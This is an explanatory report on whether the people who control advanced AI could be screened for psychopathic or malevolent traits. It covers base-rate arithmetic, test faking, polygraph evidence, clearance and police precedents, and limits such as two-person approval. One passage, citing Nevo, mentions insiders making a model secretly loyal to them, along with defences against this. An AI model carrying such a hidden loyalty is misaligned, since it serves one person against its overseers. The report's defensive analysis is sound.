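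Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates would seriously abuse the position, and that a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 6 of the 10 dangerous candidates and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 6% of the people it flags are dangerous. It clears 4 dangerous people and 891 harmless ones, so 0.45% of those it clears are dangerous, compared with 1% without the test.

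If faking halves the sensitivity to 30%, the test flags 3 dangerous candidates and clears 7, and the share of cleared candidates who are dangerous rises to 0.78%. The test still flags 99 harmless people. If the employer appointed cleared candidates at random, the test would prevent about one dangerous appointment for every 180 appointments without faking, and one for every 450 with it.

A sensitivity of 60% is optimistic for a questionnaire, even without faking. Suppose a test has a validity of .35, the figure O'Boyle and colleagues found for narcissism and misconduct, and flags the top-scoring tenth of candidates. If scores and conduct are normally distributed, it would catch about 36% of the worst-behaved 1%. If faking reduced its validity to .24, it would catch about 25%. It would need a validity of about .56 to catch 60%.

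### Adding a second measure

Suppose the employer adds ratings from former colleagues, which also have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and rejects anyone flagged by either measure. If the two measures are independent, the ratings are just as likely to flag a dangerous candidate who passed the test as one who failed it, so they catch 60% of the seven people the faked test missed.

| Screening | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of cleared people who are dangerous |
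|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00% |
| One test, no faking | 6 | 99 | 0.45% |
| One test, with faking | 3 | 99 | 0.78% |
| Faked test plus independent ratings | 7.2 on average | 188 | 0.35% |

The second measure more than halves the risk, but nearly doubles the false alarms. If the employer instead rejected only people flagged by both measures, there would be about 10 false alarms, but the screening would catch fewer than two of the ten dangerous candidates on average.

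The gain is smaller if candidates can fool both measures with the same charm. Suppose the ratings still identify six of the ten dangerous candidates, but those six include all three identified by the test. Four then get through, and they make up 0.50% of the people cleared instead of 0.35%.

If charm also halves the sensitivity of the ratings, and the same seven people pass both measures, the ratings catch no dangerous candidates that the test missed. They still reject some harmless people, so the seven make up 0.87% of those who pass, a larger share than with the test alone. A second interview is therefore likely to add less than a check of records, which a candidate's charm can't change.

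### When dangerous candidates are more common

With a base rate of 10%, 100 of the 1,000 candidates are dangerous. With no faking, the original test flags 60 of them and 90 harmless candidates, so 40% of those flagged are dangerous. It clears the other 40 dangerous candidates and 810 harmless ones, so 4.7% of those cleared are dangerous.

At a high base rate, the same test is therefore much more trustworthy when it flags someone, but much less trustworthy when it clears them. An employer might face a base rate like this if it tested only managers who had already drawn several complaints.

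### How common is psychopathy?

Nobody knows how many candidates for powerful posts are dangerous, and estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 people. Rates ranged from 0% to 21% across the samples.

| Samples | Estimated share who are psychopathic | 95% confidence interval |
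|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 1.6–7.9% |
| Assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist | 1.2% | 0–3.7% |
| Assessed with other instruments | 5.4% | 1.9–9.5% |
| General community | 1.9% | 0–5.0% |
| University students | 8.1% | 5.7–10.6% |
| Staff of organisations | 12.9% | 3.2–24.7% |

The Checklist gives a low figure partly because several of its items are about crime. Many of the other studies used questionnaires, and their figures depend largely on the cut-off the researchers chose.

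The 12.9% figure for organisations shows the problem. It comes from only three studies of 668 people in total. In one, Babiak and colleagues' study of managers, 4.4% reached a lenient cut-off on the Checklist. The other two gave questionnaires to purchasing staff and to employees of an advertising agency, fewer than a tenth of whom were senior managers. The purchasing study counted people as psychopathic if they scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above a comparison group's average. If scores are normally distributed, that rule would label about 7% of the comparison group itself psychopathic.

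The instrument may not explain all the differences. When Sanz-García and colleagues analysed instrument type and sample type together, only sample type remained statistically significant. But 16 samples are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

For most adults, about 1% is a reasonable base rate if "psychopathic" means meeting the Checklist's standard. For leaders, the 4.4% from Babiak and colleagues is probably the best available, although it is based on nine people. The base rate greatly affects a screener's results. If it were 1.2%, about 7% of the candidates flagged by the original test would be psychopathic, as would 0.5% of those it cleared. If it were 12.9%, the figures would be 47% and 6%.

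These are also estimates of psychopathy, which is an imperfect guide to danger, because some psychopathic people would never abuse a post and some other people would.

### The polygraph as a real case

The same arithmetic applies to the US government's use of the polygraph, or lie detector, which records bodily changes such as heart rate while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs, particularly their use in screening staff for national security.

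The council measured accuracy with an index that can be read as the chance that a liar's chart looks more suspicious than a truthful person's. The index is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Its median was 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations. If scores are normally distributed, the test in the worked example would have an index of about 0.86 without faking and 0.70 with it.

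The National Research Council believed that these medians overstate the polygraph's accuracy in practice. Laboratory participants lied about mock crimes and had little to lose. In real investigations, examiners often had other information about the suspect, which could have influenced the result. Screening is harder still, because the examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may not be sure what counts.

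To show what even a good test could achieve, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, used to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. The last two rows of the table are derived from the Council's figures.

| Result | Set to catch most spies | Set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
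| Spies cleared | 2 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of cleared people who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an agency that cleared everyone without testing would classify 99.9% of them correctly.

The polygraph looks far better in criminal investigations, because a large share of suspects are guilty. The National Research Council calculated that if half the suspects are guilty, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.80 catches half the liars, 81% of the people it flags would be guilty. If the same test were used in a workforce where one person in 1,000 is a spy, 0.4% of the people it flags would be spies.

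The council concluded that the polygraph is not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, because they would have to accuse too many loyal people or miss too many serious threats. The Energy Department, whose laboratories the review focused on, ended general polygraph screening in October 2006 (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) found that the quality of research had changed little and that the council's conclusions still held, though supporters of the polygraph continue to claim an accuracy of 90% or more.

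### Can psychopathic people beat the polygraph?

Two prison experiments found no sign that psychopaths can beat a lie detector, though many people assume they can because they feel little fear. *Psychopathy and Detection of Deception in a Prison Population* (Raskin, 1975) tested 24 psychopathic prisoners and 24 others. Half of each group took $20 from a drawer, and all 48 then denied it. Each man could earn $20, about 27 days' prison pay, by passing. None of the guilty men passed, though three had inconclusive results. The test was about equally accurate for psychopaths and the other prisoners.

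Critics objected that the prisoners faced no real threat and that the examiner who judged the charts had also met the men. Patrick addressed both objections in *The validity of lie detection with criminal psychopaths*, which tested another 48 prisoners. Guilty psychopaths were again no harder to catch than other guilty men. When inconclusive results were excluded, the test caught 87% of the guilty but correctly cleared only 56% of the innocent. If it cleared harmless candidates at the same rate in the worked example, about 436 of the 990 would fail.

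A master's thesis, *Psychopathy and the Polygraph* (2017), found instead that among 36 people who were not criminals, those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to pass. All three studies are small, so they can't rule out a modest advantage. There is even less evidence on Machiavellianism. The National Research Council describes one experiment in which people high in the trait reacted more strongly when guilty than when innocent, which would make them easier to catch.

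Psychopathy may matter more in the concealed information test, a different kind of polygraph test. The examiner lists several possible details of a crime, such as different escape routes, and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. *Psychopathy and Physiological Detection of Concealed Information* (Verschuere, Crombez and colleagues, 2006) found that antisocial people sometimes react less, which could help them escape detection. It found no such link for emotional coldness, so the test may miss impulsive offenders more often than cold, controlled ones. But the test requires a known secret to ask about, which rules it out for most screening.

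Lying doesn't seem to take psychopathic people less mental effort either. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature* (Verschuere and in 't Hout, 2016) found that 52 violent offenders were slower and made more mistakes when they lied, and that psychopathy made no clear difference.

People in these experiments lied about past events, whereas an employer wants to know what a candidate will do. The National Research Council also warned that people can learn to alter their bodily responses, and that serious spies have the strongest reasons to try.

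### Choosing the best of those who passed

Employers usually choose the most impressive of the candidates who pass a screening. This can undo the benefit of the screening if the same skill helps people pass the test and impress interviewers.

Suppose five of the ten dangerous candidates fake so well that the test never catches them, and the other five can't fake at all. The test catches three of those who can't fake, which gives the 30% overall sensitivity in the worked example. The seven who pass include all five skilled fakers.

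Interviewers now score the 898 cleared candidates. The table shows what share of the people they choose would be dangerous, depending on how much better dangerous candidates interview than harmless ones. It assumes both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Dangerous candidates' average advantage | Employer chooses roughly the top half | Employer chooses roughly the top 2% |
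|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 standard deviation | 1.3% | 5.2% |

Even with the smaller advantage, dangerous people make up a larger share of the top 2% than of the original 1,000 candidates. The problem is therefore worst for powerful posts, where competition is strongest. An advantage of a full standard deviation is probably an overestimate, since narcissists seem to have only a modest advantage in interviews and psychopathic people may have none.

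In ordinary hiring, too, faking can favour the wrong people. Joseph Rosse, who compared 197 applicants at a ski resort with 73 employees, told the Los Angeles Times that less qualified applicants gain most from faking because they have more room to improve their scores (*Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*). *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures, Hiring Decisions* followed 162 people hired to sell medicines, who took the same questionnaire when they applied and after they were hired. About half had faked at least one part, and the fakers performed worse than the others.

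Adding a measure that is harder to fake can help. *Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions* (Peterson, Griffith and Converse, 2009) describes simulations in which faking usually did less damage to predictions of job performance when the employer combined a personality test with a test of cognitive ability. However, adding a cognitive test wouldn't protect an employer from a clever, dangerous candidate.

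### When a weak screen is still worth using

In the worked example with faking, the test flags 33 harmless people for every dangerous one. Rejecting everyone it flags makes sense only if keeping out one dangerous person is worth turning away 33 harmless ones. That trade-off is hard to justify when hiring a shop assistant but may be reasonable for a job in which one person could harm thousands. The employer loses little if it has plenty of other good candidates, but the people it rejects still lose a job they might have had.

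The employer can avoid rejecting some harmless candidates by investigating those it flags instead of rejecting them all. The National Research Council recommended that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. In medicine, a weak screening test is useful when doctors can follow it with a more accurate one, but the council found no such follow-up test for spies. An employer could check records and talk to former staff for only the 102 flagged candidates instead of all 1,000. It would still miss the seven dangerous candidates who passed.

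A weak test can also deter people with secrets from applying, or lead them to confess, if they believe it works. The National Research Council thought this could be a benefit of the polygraph, but found no evidence that a working machine produces more confessions than a fake one. The effect would probably fade once people learned how often the test fails.

The main danger is that employers become less careful about candidates who pass. If a test catches three of ten dangerous candidates but leads the employer to skip reference checks that would have caught four, the employer would have been safer without the test.

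## Could the people who control advanced AI be screened?

AI companies could screen the staff who work with their models, and boards could screen the executives they appoint. But a capable, determined person could fool any existing character test, and it would be hard to make founders, controlling owners or elected leaders take one. The vetting that governments and AI companies were discussing in late 2026 was also aimed mainly at spies and thieves, not at people with strong dark traits.

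### The case for a test that people can't fake

The best-known argument for screening powerful people comes from Althaus and Baumann's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They define malevolent people as those who are very high in at least some of the dark tetrad traits, and argue that such people often rise to power. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such a leader could do more lasting harm with advanced AI, because it might allow one person or a small group to stay in power permanently. Althaus and Baumann also expect malevolent people to ignore more warning signs when developing AI and to be more willing to threaten rivals.

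They would like to see screening for heads of government, chief executives, and the people whose feedback shapes how an advanced AI system behaves. If it ever becomes possible to copy a human brain onto a computer, they would also screen the first people to be copied. They worry most about people who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive. Such people rarely get a diagnosis because they have the self-control to stay out of prison and no reason to see a psychiatrist.

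Althaus and Baumann think that smart candidates can easily fool questionnaires and interviews, and they consider several alternatives:

- ratings from peers and former associates, although a candidate may have charmed or bribed them
- extensive background checks, perhaps by private investigators
- tests that infer personality from how people perform tasks, which they think have low validity so far
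- brain measurements that might show pleasure, or a lack of distress, when someone sees others in pain

Screening with brain measurements would need far more research. Scientists would have to develop the test mainly by studying psychopaths who got caught, so it might not detect those with more self-control.

Before Hitler, Stalin and Mao took power, many people suspected that they were malevolent. Althaus and Baumann argue that suspicion was not enough to stop them, because supporters could dismiss an accusation as slander and accusers risked reprisals. A test that everyone trusted could have turned private suspicion into common knowledge. But that trust would have had to be very strong, since supporters could have called the test result slander too.

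Althaus and Baumann describe the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider risks, such as war and the spread of extremism, as fairly weak. They also acknowledge that governments could use a test to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and that a test would sometimes be wrong and would judge people by traits they can't change instead of by what they have done. They add that companies might not want a test, because some dark traits can help an executive negotiate or win public approval. They are unsure that even a perfect test would become widespread, but they point out that people already accept very intrusive checks for top-secret security clearances.

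Four years later, *What is malevolence?* reported that intelligent, well-adjusted people could still manipulate every available measure. It also showed how hard it would be to set a cut-off. Among more than 37,000 people who completed a dark trait questionnaire, almost 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Some of them were presumably just angry with somebody, and an employer who disqualified everyone who agreed would reject about one candidate in six.

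*What is malevolence?* also argues that people with dark traits can have sincere moral convictions. Stalin, for example, repeatedly risked prison for communism before he came to power. Devotion to an AI company's mission is therefore weak evidence that someone would use power well.

### Optimists and their critics

In 2024 a supporter of screening made an optimistic case for it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. The supporter argued that an imperfect screen is probably better than none, and that small, sympathetic organisations could try it first, treating the result as one piece of information among many. Their experience could then help researchers improve the tests.

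A psychologist who wrote a doctoral thesis on reducing this kind of faking replied that there were probably few easy gains left. Measures that are harder to fake tend to be much noisier, so the fakeable ones often predict an individual's behaviour better despite the faking. The US Air Force researchers found the same pattern when they compared forced-choice and ordinary questionnaires. The psychologist also thought that a test accurate enough to help might require unacceptable intrusions, such as collecting all of a person's online writing without permission.

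Another contributor suggested combining several noisy measures with unrelated errors. Possible measures include how people's pupils react to distressing pictures, how strongly they startle, and how their brains respond to frightened faces. The contributor warned that many of the known effects are small.

Suppose five such tests each correlate at .20 with callousness. If their errors are unrelated, their average correlates with callousness at about .42. If the tests correlate at .30 with one another because they share some errors, the average's correlation with callousness is only .30. Even .42 is below the .56 that a test would need to catch 60% of the worst-behaved 1%, and callousness predicts conduct only imperfectly.

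Some police forces use staged tests, such as leaving cash where an officer will find it. Officers who can't tell which situations are tests have to behave well all the time to be sure of passing. These tests should work on impulsive or greedy people, but someone waiting for a bigger opportunity would return the cash. It would also be hard to stage a convincing chance to take control of an advanced AI system.

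Commenters on Althaus and Baumann's original article raised practical problems with screening. Nobody can make election candidates take a test. Tests for psychopathy already exist, but hardly any employers use them, which suggests strong resistance. People may also fear losing their friends and any future job over a bad result, so even harmless people would have a reason to oppose testing. One suggested remedy is to keep results private and use them only to bar people from a few very powerful posts.

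Competition is another obstacle. If ruthless people are good at winning followers or customers, an organisation that turns them away may lose to one that doesn't. An AI company that rejected a brilliant but callous executive might soon be competing against a company run by that person. Some people who take the danger seriously have lost confidence in technical tests and now put more hope in investigative journalism and support for whistleblowers.

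### Clearances, nuclear staff and police

Governments already screen people for some sensitive jobs. The table compares three American examples.

| | Security clearance | Nuclear weapons work | Police recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is assessed | People who need classified information | People who guard, handle or could launch nuclear weapons, or who work with weapons material | New officers |
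| How | Detailed questionnaire, record checks, interviews with people who know them, and a polygraph for some posts | Background, medical and psychological checks, drug tests, and reports from supervisors | Written personality test and an interview with a psychologist |
| How often | Continuous record checks, which are replacing full reviews every 5 to 15 years | Constant observation, with a full review every year in the Energy Department's programme | Usually once, and again if an officer's conduct causes concern |
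| Who can remove someone | The government agency | A supervisor at once, then a senior official after a review | The police force |

A security clearance investigation covers matters such as debt, crime, drug use, foreign contacts and lying to investigators. It can include psychological conditions, but it isn't designed to measure dark traits. It seems best suited to catching impulsive people, who are more likely to have debts or arrests.

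There is little good evidence on how much harm clearances prevent, because no agency will test this by giving secrets to people who failed the screening. In one of the serious known failures, the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow. Many Americans who spied for other countries began only after they had been cleared, which is a reason to keep checking people after they are hired. The president and members of Congress get access to secrets by being elected and don't need a clearance.

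The programmes for nuclear staff come closer to assessing character. In the Energy Department's version, a psychologist interviews each person every year and gives a written test every third year. Supervisors must immediately take anyone they believe is unreliable off sensitive work, before the review is complete. The military's own programme removed several per cent of the people it covered each year in the 1970s and 1980s, often for drug or alcohol problems.

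Nobody knows what those people would have done if they had stayed. No American has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but coded locks and a strict rule against anyone being alone with a weapon also guard against this. The screening doesn't guarantee honesty. In 2014 the Air Force discovered that dozens of missile officers who had passed it were involved in cheating on proficiency tests.

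These programmes also don't cover the person who can order a launch. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force took him off the course.

Police recruitment is the clearest precedent for psychological testing. Many American states require it, and psychologists often use the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. Some scores on tests like this correlate with later complaints and discipline, but generally only weakly. Researchers can study only the recruits who were hired, so they can't tell how many of those rejected would have become bad officers.

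### What US law allows

Police forces usually give these psychological tests after making a job offer, because the Americans with Disabilities Act bans medical examinations before then, including tests that could reveal a mental disorder. A clinician's assessment for psychopathy would probably have to wait until after the offer too.

After making a conditional offer, an employer can require a medical examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has to take one. The employer must keep the results confidential. If it uses them to reject someone because of a disability, it must show that the reason is related to the job and necessary for the business. For existing staff, the examination itself must be related to the job and necessary for the business.

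An AI company could give a psychological examination to everyone joining the team that handles its most sensitive models, as long as it waited until after offering them the job. Testing people already on the team would be harder, although the danger posed by their access might justify it.

A separate law restricts lie detectors, though government agencies are exempt. American employers gave about 1.7 million polygraph tests in 1985, but since 1988 the law has barred most private companies from using them. The ban also covers similar devices used to judge whether a person is honest, so it might apply to some of the brain and pupil measurements that supporters of screening hope to develop.

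### What governments and AI companies do now

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence and intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their technology. This help may include "assisting with personnel vetting". The memorandum does not specify what the vetting should look for.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a way to do it. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, and this included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, but companies still worry that it could do the same with future models. Just Security argues that careful vetting would let companies keep their foreign researchers, and that the checks should depend on what each person can reach:

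| Access | Proposed checks |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and government watch lists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of dangerous abilities | A review of travel, business ties and other contacts with certain countries |
| The ability to copy a model or disable its safeguards | Checks adapted from security clearances, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring |

Grading the checks this way makes sense for any kind of danger. But the proposal emphasises foreign influence and money problems, so a callous, manipulative American with no debts or foreign ties would probably pass.

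The forum post *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* recommends that chipmakers, AI companies and AI regulators screen new staff for traits such as deceitfulness and emotional coldness. It attributes at least a quarter of cyber breaches to insiders, but that figure includes breaches caused by carelessness, which a test for dark traits would do little to prevent.

AI companies also try to control access directly. In 2025, Anthropic announced that two people would have to authorise access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for these weights. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the most capable governments. A speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting models, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing level 2 and moving towards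 level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. However, it describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which outsiders used a contractor's access to reach an unreleased Anthropic model, which vetting Anthropic's own employees would not have prevented.

The main proposals for governing AI companies concern their models and procedures. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers protect their systems against internal and external threats. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*,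 Anthropic also proposes protecting whistleblowers and giving the government power to block risky models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most prominent recent outline for an AI law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, but none of the outline's five principles is an assessment of the people in charge. The principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the development of the most advanced models.

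There seems to be no public evidence that any leading AI company tests its staff, executives or owners for dark traits. Some of these proposals could still expose a dangerous executive, because an evaluator or a protected whistleblower may see misconduct that a board would otherwise miss. But they would do so only after the executive had gained power.

### Screening staff with access to models

A company can require vetting for anyone who works with its most sensitive models, and a government can impose the same requirement through contracts or export licences. The company can also act on the result fairly easily, because it can move someone to other work without dismissing them.

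The main difficulty is the number of people. If 100 employees have access and each has a 2% chance of being willing to misuse it, there is an 87% chance that at least one is willing. A screen that halved the share of such people to 1% would lower that chance only to 63%.

Managers could also misuse screening to get rid of critics. A vague finding that someone is "manipulative" would give them an excuse to remove an employee who had reported a safety problem. California, where most leading American AI companies have their headquarters, offers some protection. An employer there that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must get the person's written permission and let them ask for a copy of the report.

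Just Security describes this law as an obstacle, because a company can't show a suspected spy everything it knows. It suggests the government could keep the secret material and send the company only a recommendation. That might be reasonable for spying, but employees can't challenge evidence they never see. Character assessments need much less secrecy, so a company could give its reasons and let people appeal to a panel outside their management.

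### Screening executives and officials

A board can require candidates for chief executive to agree to a search of their records and to interviews with former subordinates chosen by the board. The board has the most power before the appointment, because afterwards the chief executive controls much of the information that reaches it and may have helped choose its members. A board that wants to repeat the assessment should therefore include that requirement in the original contract.

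Rivals inside a company might try to influence the assessment or leak damaging parts of it. It would help if directors with no favourite candidate chose the assessor, since experts tend to lean towards the side that hires them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system that rates and assigns independent evaluators so that AI companies can't pick a lenient one. Boards could hire character assessors in a similar way.

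In the United States, the FBI investigates many of the president's nominees for senior government posts, and the Senate votes on whether to confirm them. The Senate could ask for more information about how nominees have treated their subordinates. Senators from the president's party have a reason to overlook a bad personality score and their opponents have a reason to exaggerate its importance, so a disputed score would probably change few votes. Documented incidents of mistreatment would be harder to explain away.

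### Screening founders and owners

A founder who controls a company doesn't apply to anyone for the job. If the founder holds most of the votes, directors who insisted on an assessment could lose their seats. Early investors have more leverage because the founder still needs their money, but they may be reluctant to offend the founder of a promising company. Once the company is rich, only the law is likely to be able to force the founder to take an assessment.

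Banking provides a precedent. In Britain and the European Union, anyone who wants to buy 10% or more of a bank needs approval from a regulator, who considers the buyer's reputation. American regulators can block a takeover of a bank if they doubt the buyer's integrity. These checks cover the buyer's finances and past conduct, not personality.

A government could introduce similar approval for anyone who controls a company that trains the most advanced AI. This would be simpler for new owners than for existing ones. If an existing owner failed, the regulator would need the power to suspend their voting rights or make them sell their shares, and the owner would go to court.

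This kind of screening would also be the most tempting to misuse. A government could refuse approval to an owner who criticised it and approve a friend with a worse record. Basing decisions on documented conduct, such as fraud or retaliation against whistleblowers, would make this harder, as would an independent regulator and a right of appeal. A personality score would be a poor basis because a biased assessor could skew the judgements it depends on.

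Elected leaders are even harder to screen. The US Constitution sets the qualifications for president, and Congress can't add a psychological test by passing an ordinary law. A political party could ask its candidates to take one, but because parties want to win, it might overlook a bad result from a popular candidate.

### Limiting what one person can do

The main alternative to screening is to limit how much harm any one person can do. Some of Althaus and Baumann's critics think that institutions explain more of how leaders behave than personality does. For example, a malevolent leader in a democracy gains little by killing rivals, whereas a dictator with an ordinary personality may kill them to survive. Althaus and Baumann accept that institutions matter a lot, but argue that a leader's character can also make a substantial difference, at least in autocracies.

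An AI company's most important limit is on who can copy the model's weights. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explains that anyone who has the weights can run the model cheaply and escape many of the company's other defences, such as user monitoring. Someone involved in training could also try to make a model secretly loyal to them. A company can make this harder by keeping tamper-proof records of its training data and having other people test the finished model for hidden behaviour.

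Requiring two people to approve a dangerous action can greatly reduce the risk of misuse. Suppose 2% of the staff would approve a theft, and a computer picks the approvers at random. The chance that a single approver would allow the theft is 1 in 50, but the chance that two approvers would both allow it is about 1 in 2,500.

But these limits are weakest against the people who have the power to change them. A dishonest chief executive who picks the approvers can choose two loyal friends. An owner might abolish the rule, or claim that an emergency justifies an exception.

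AI could also remove a limit that governments have always relied on, leaders' need for other people to carry out their orders. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that soldiers and civil servants often have different values from the president. An AI system that did their work might obey any order. One proposed remedy is to require Congress's consent before the government makes major use of such systems, much as the Senate confirms senior officials.

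Some limits on one powerful person give more power to another. The White House memorandum tells agencies to make sure no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This would stop a company's owner from interfering with a military operation, but it would also stop the company from switching the system off if an official used it illegally.

### Why use both

Screening and limits can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. In the example with two approvers, a screen that cut the share of willing thieves from 2% to 1% would lower the chance of picking two of them by three-quarters, from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 10,000.

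Limits also reduce the number of people who need an intrusive assessment. If no ordinary engineer can copy a model alone, a company can concentrate on the few people who could change that limit, including its executives and the administrators of its security systems. With ten people to assess instead of a thousand, it can study their records and talk to many of their former colleagues.

Limits on power can also make later assessments more accurate. Subordinates will speak more freely about an executive who can't easily punish them. Requiring a second signature on important decisions creates a record of who tried to get around the rule and who refused to sign. A patient person may still behave perfectly until the rule no longer applies to them, so the best time to check that record is before giving anyone the power to change the rule.
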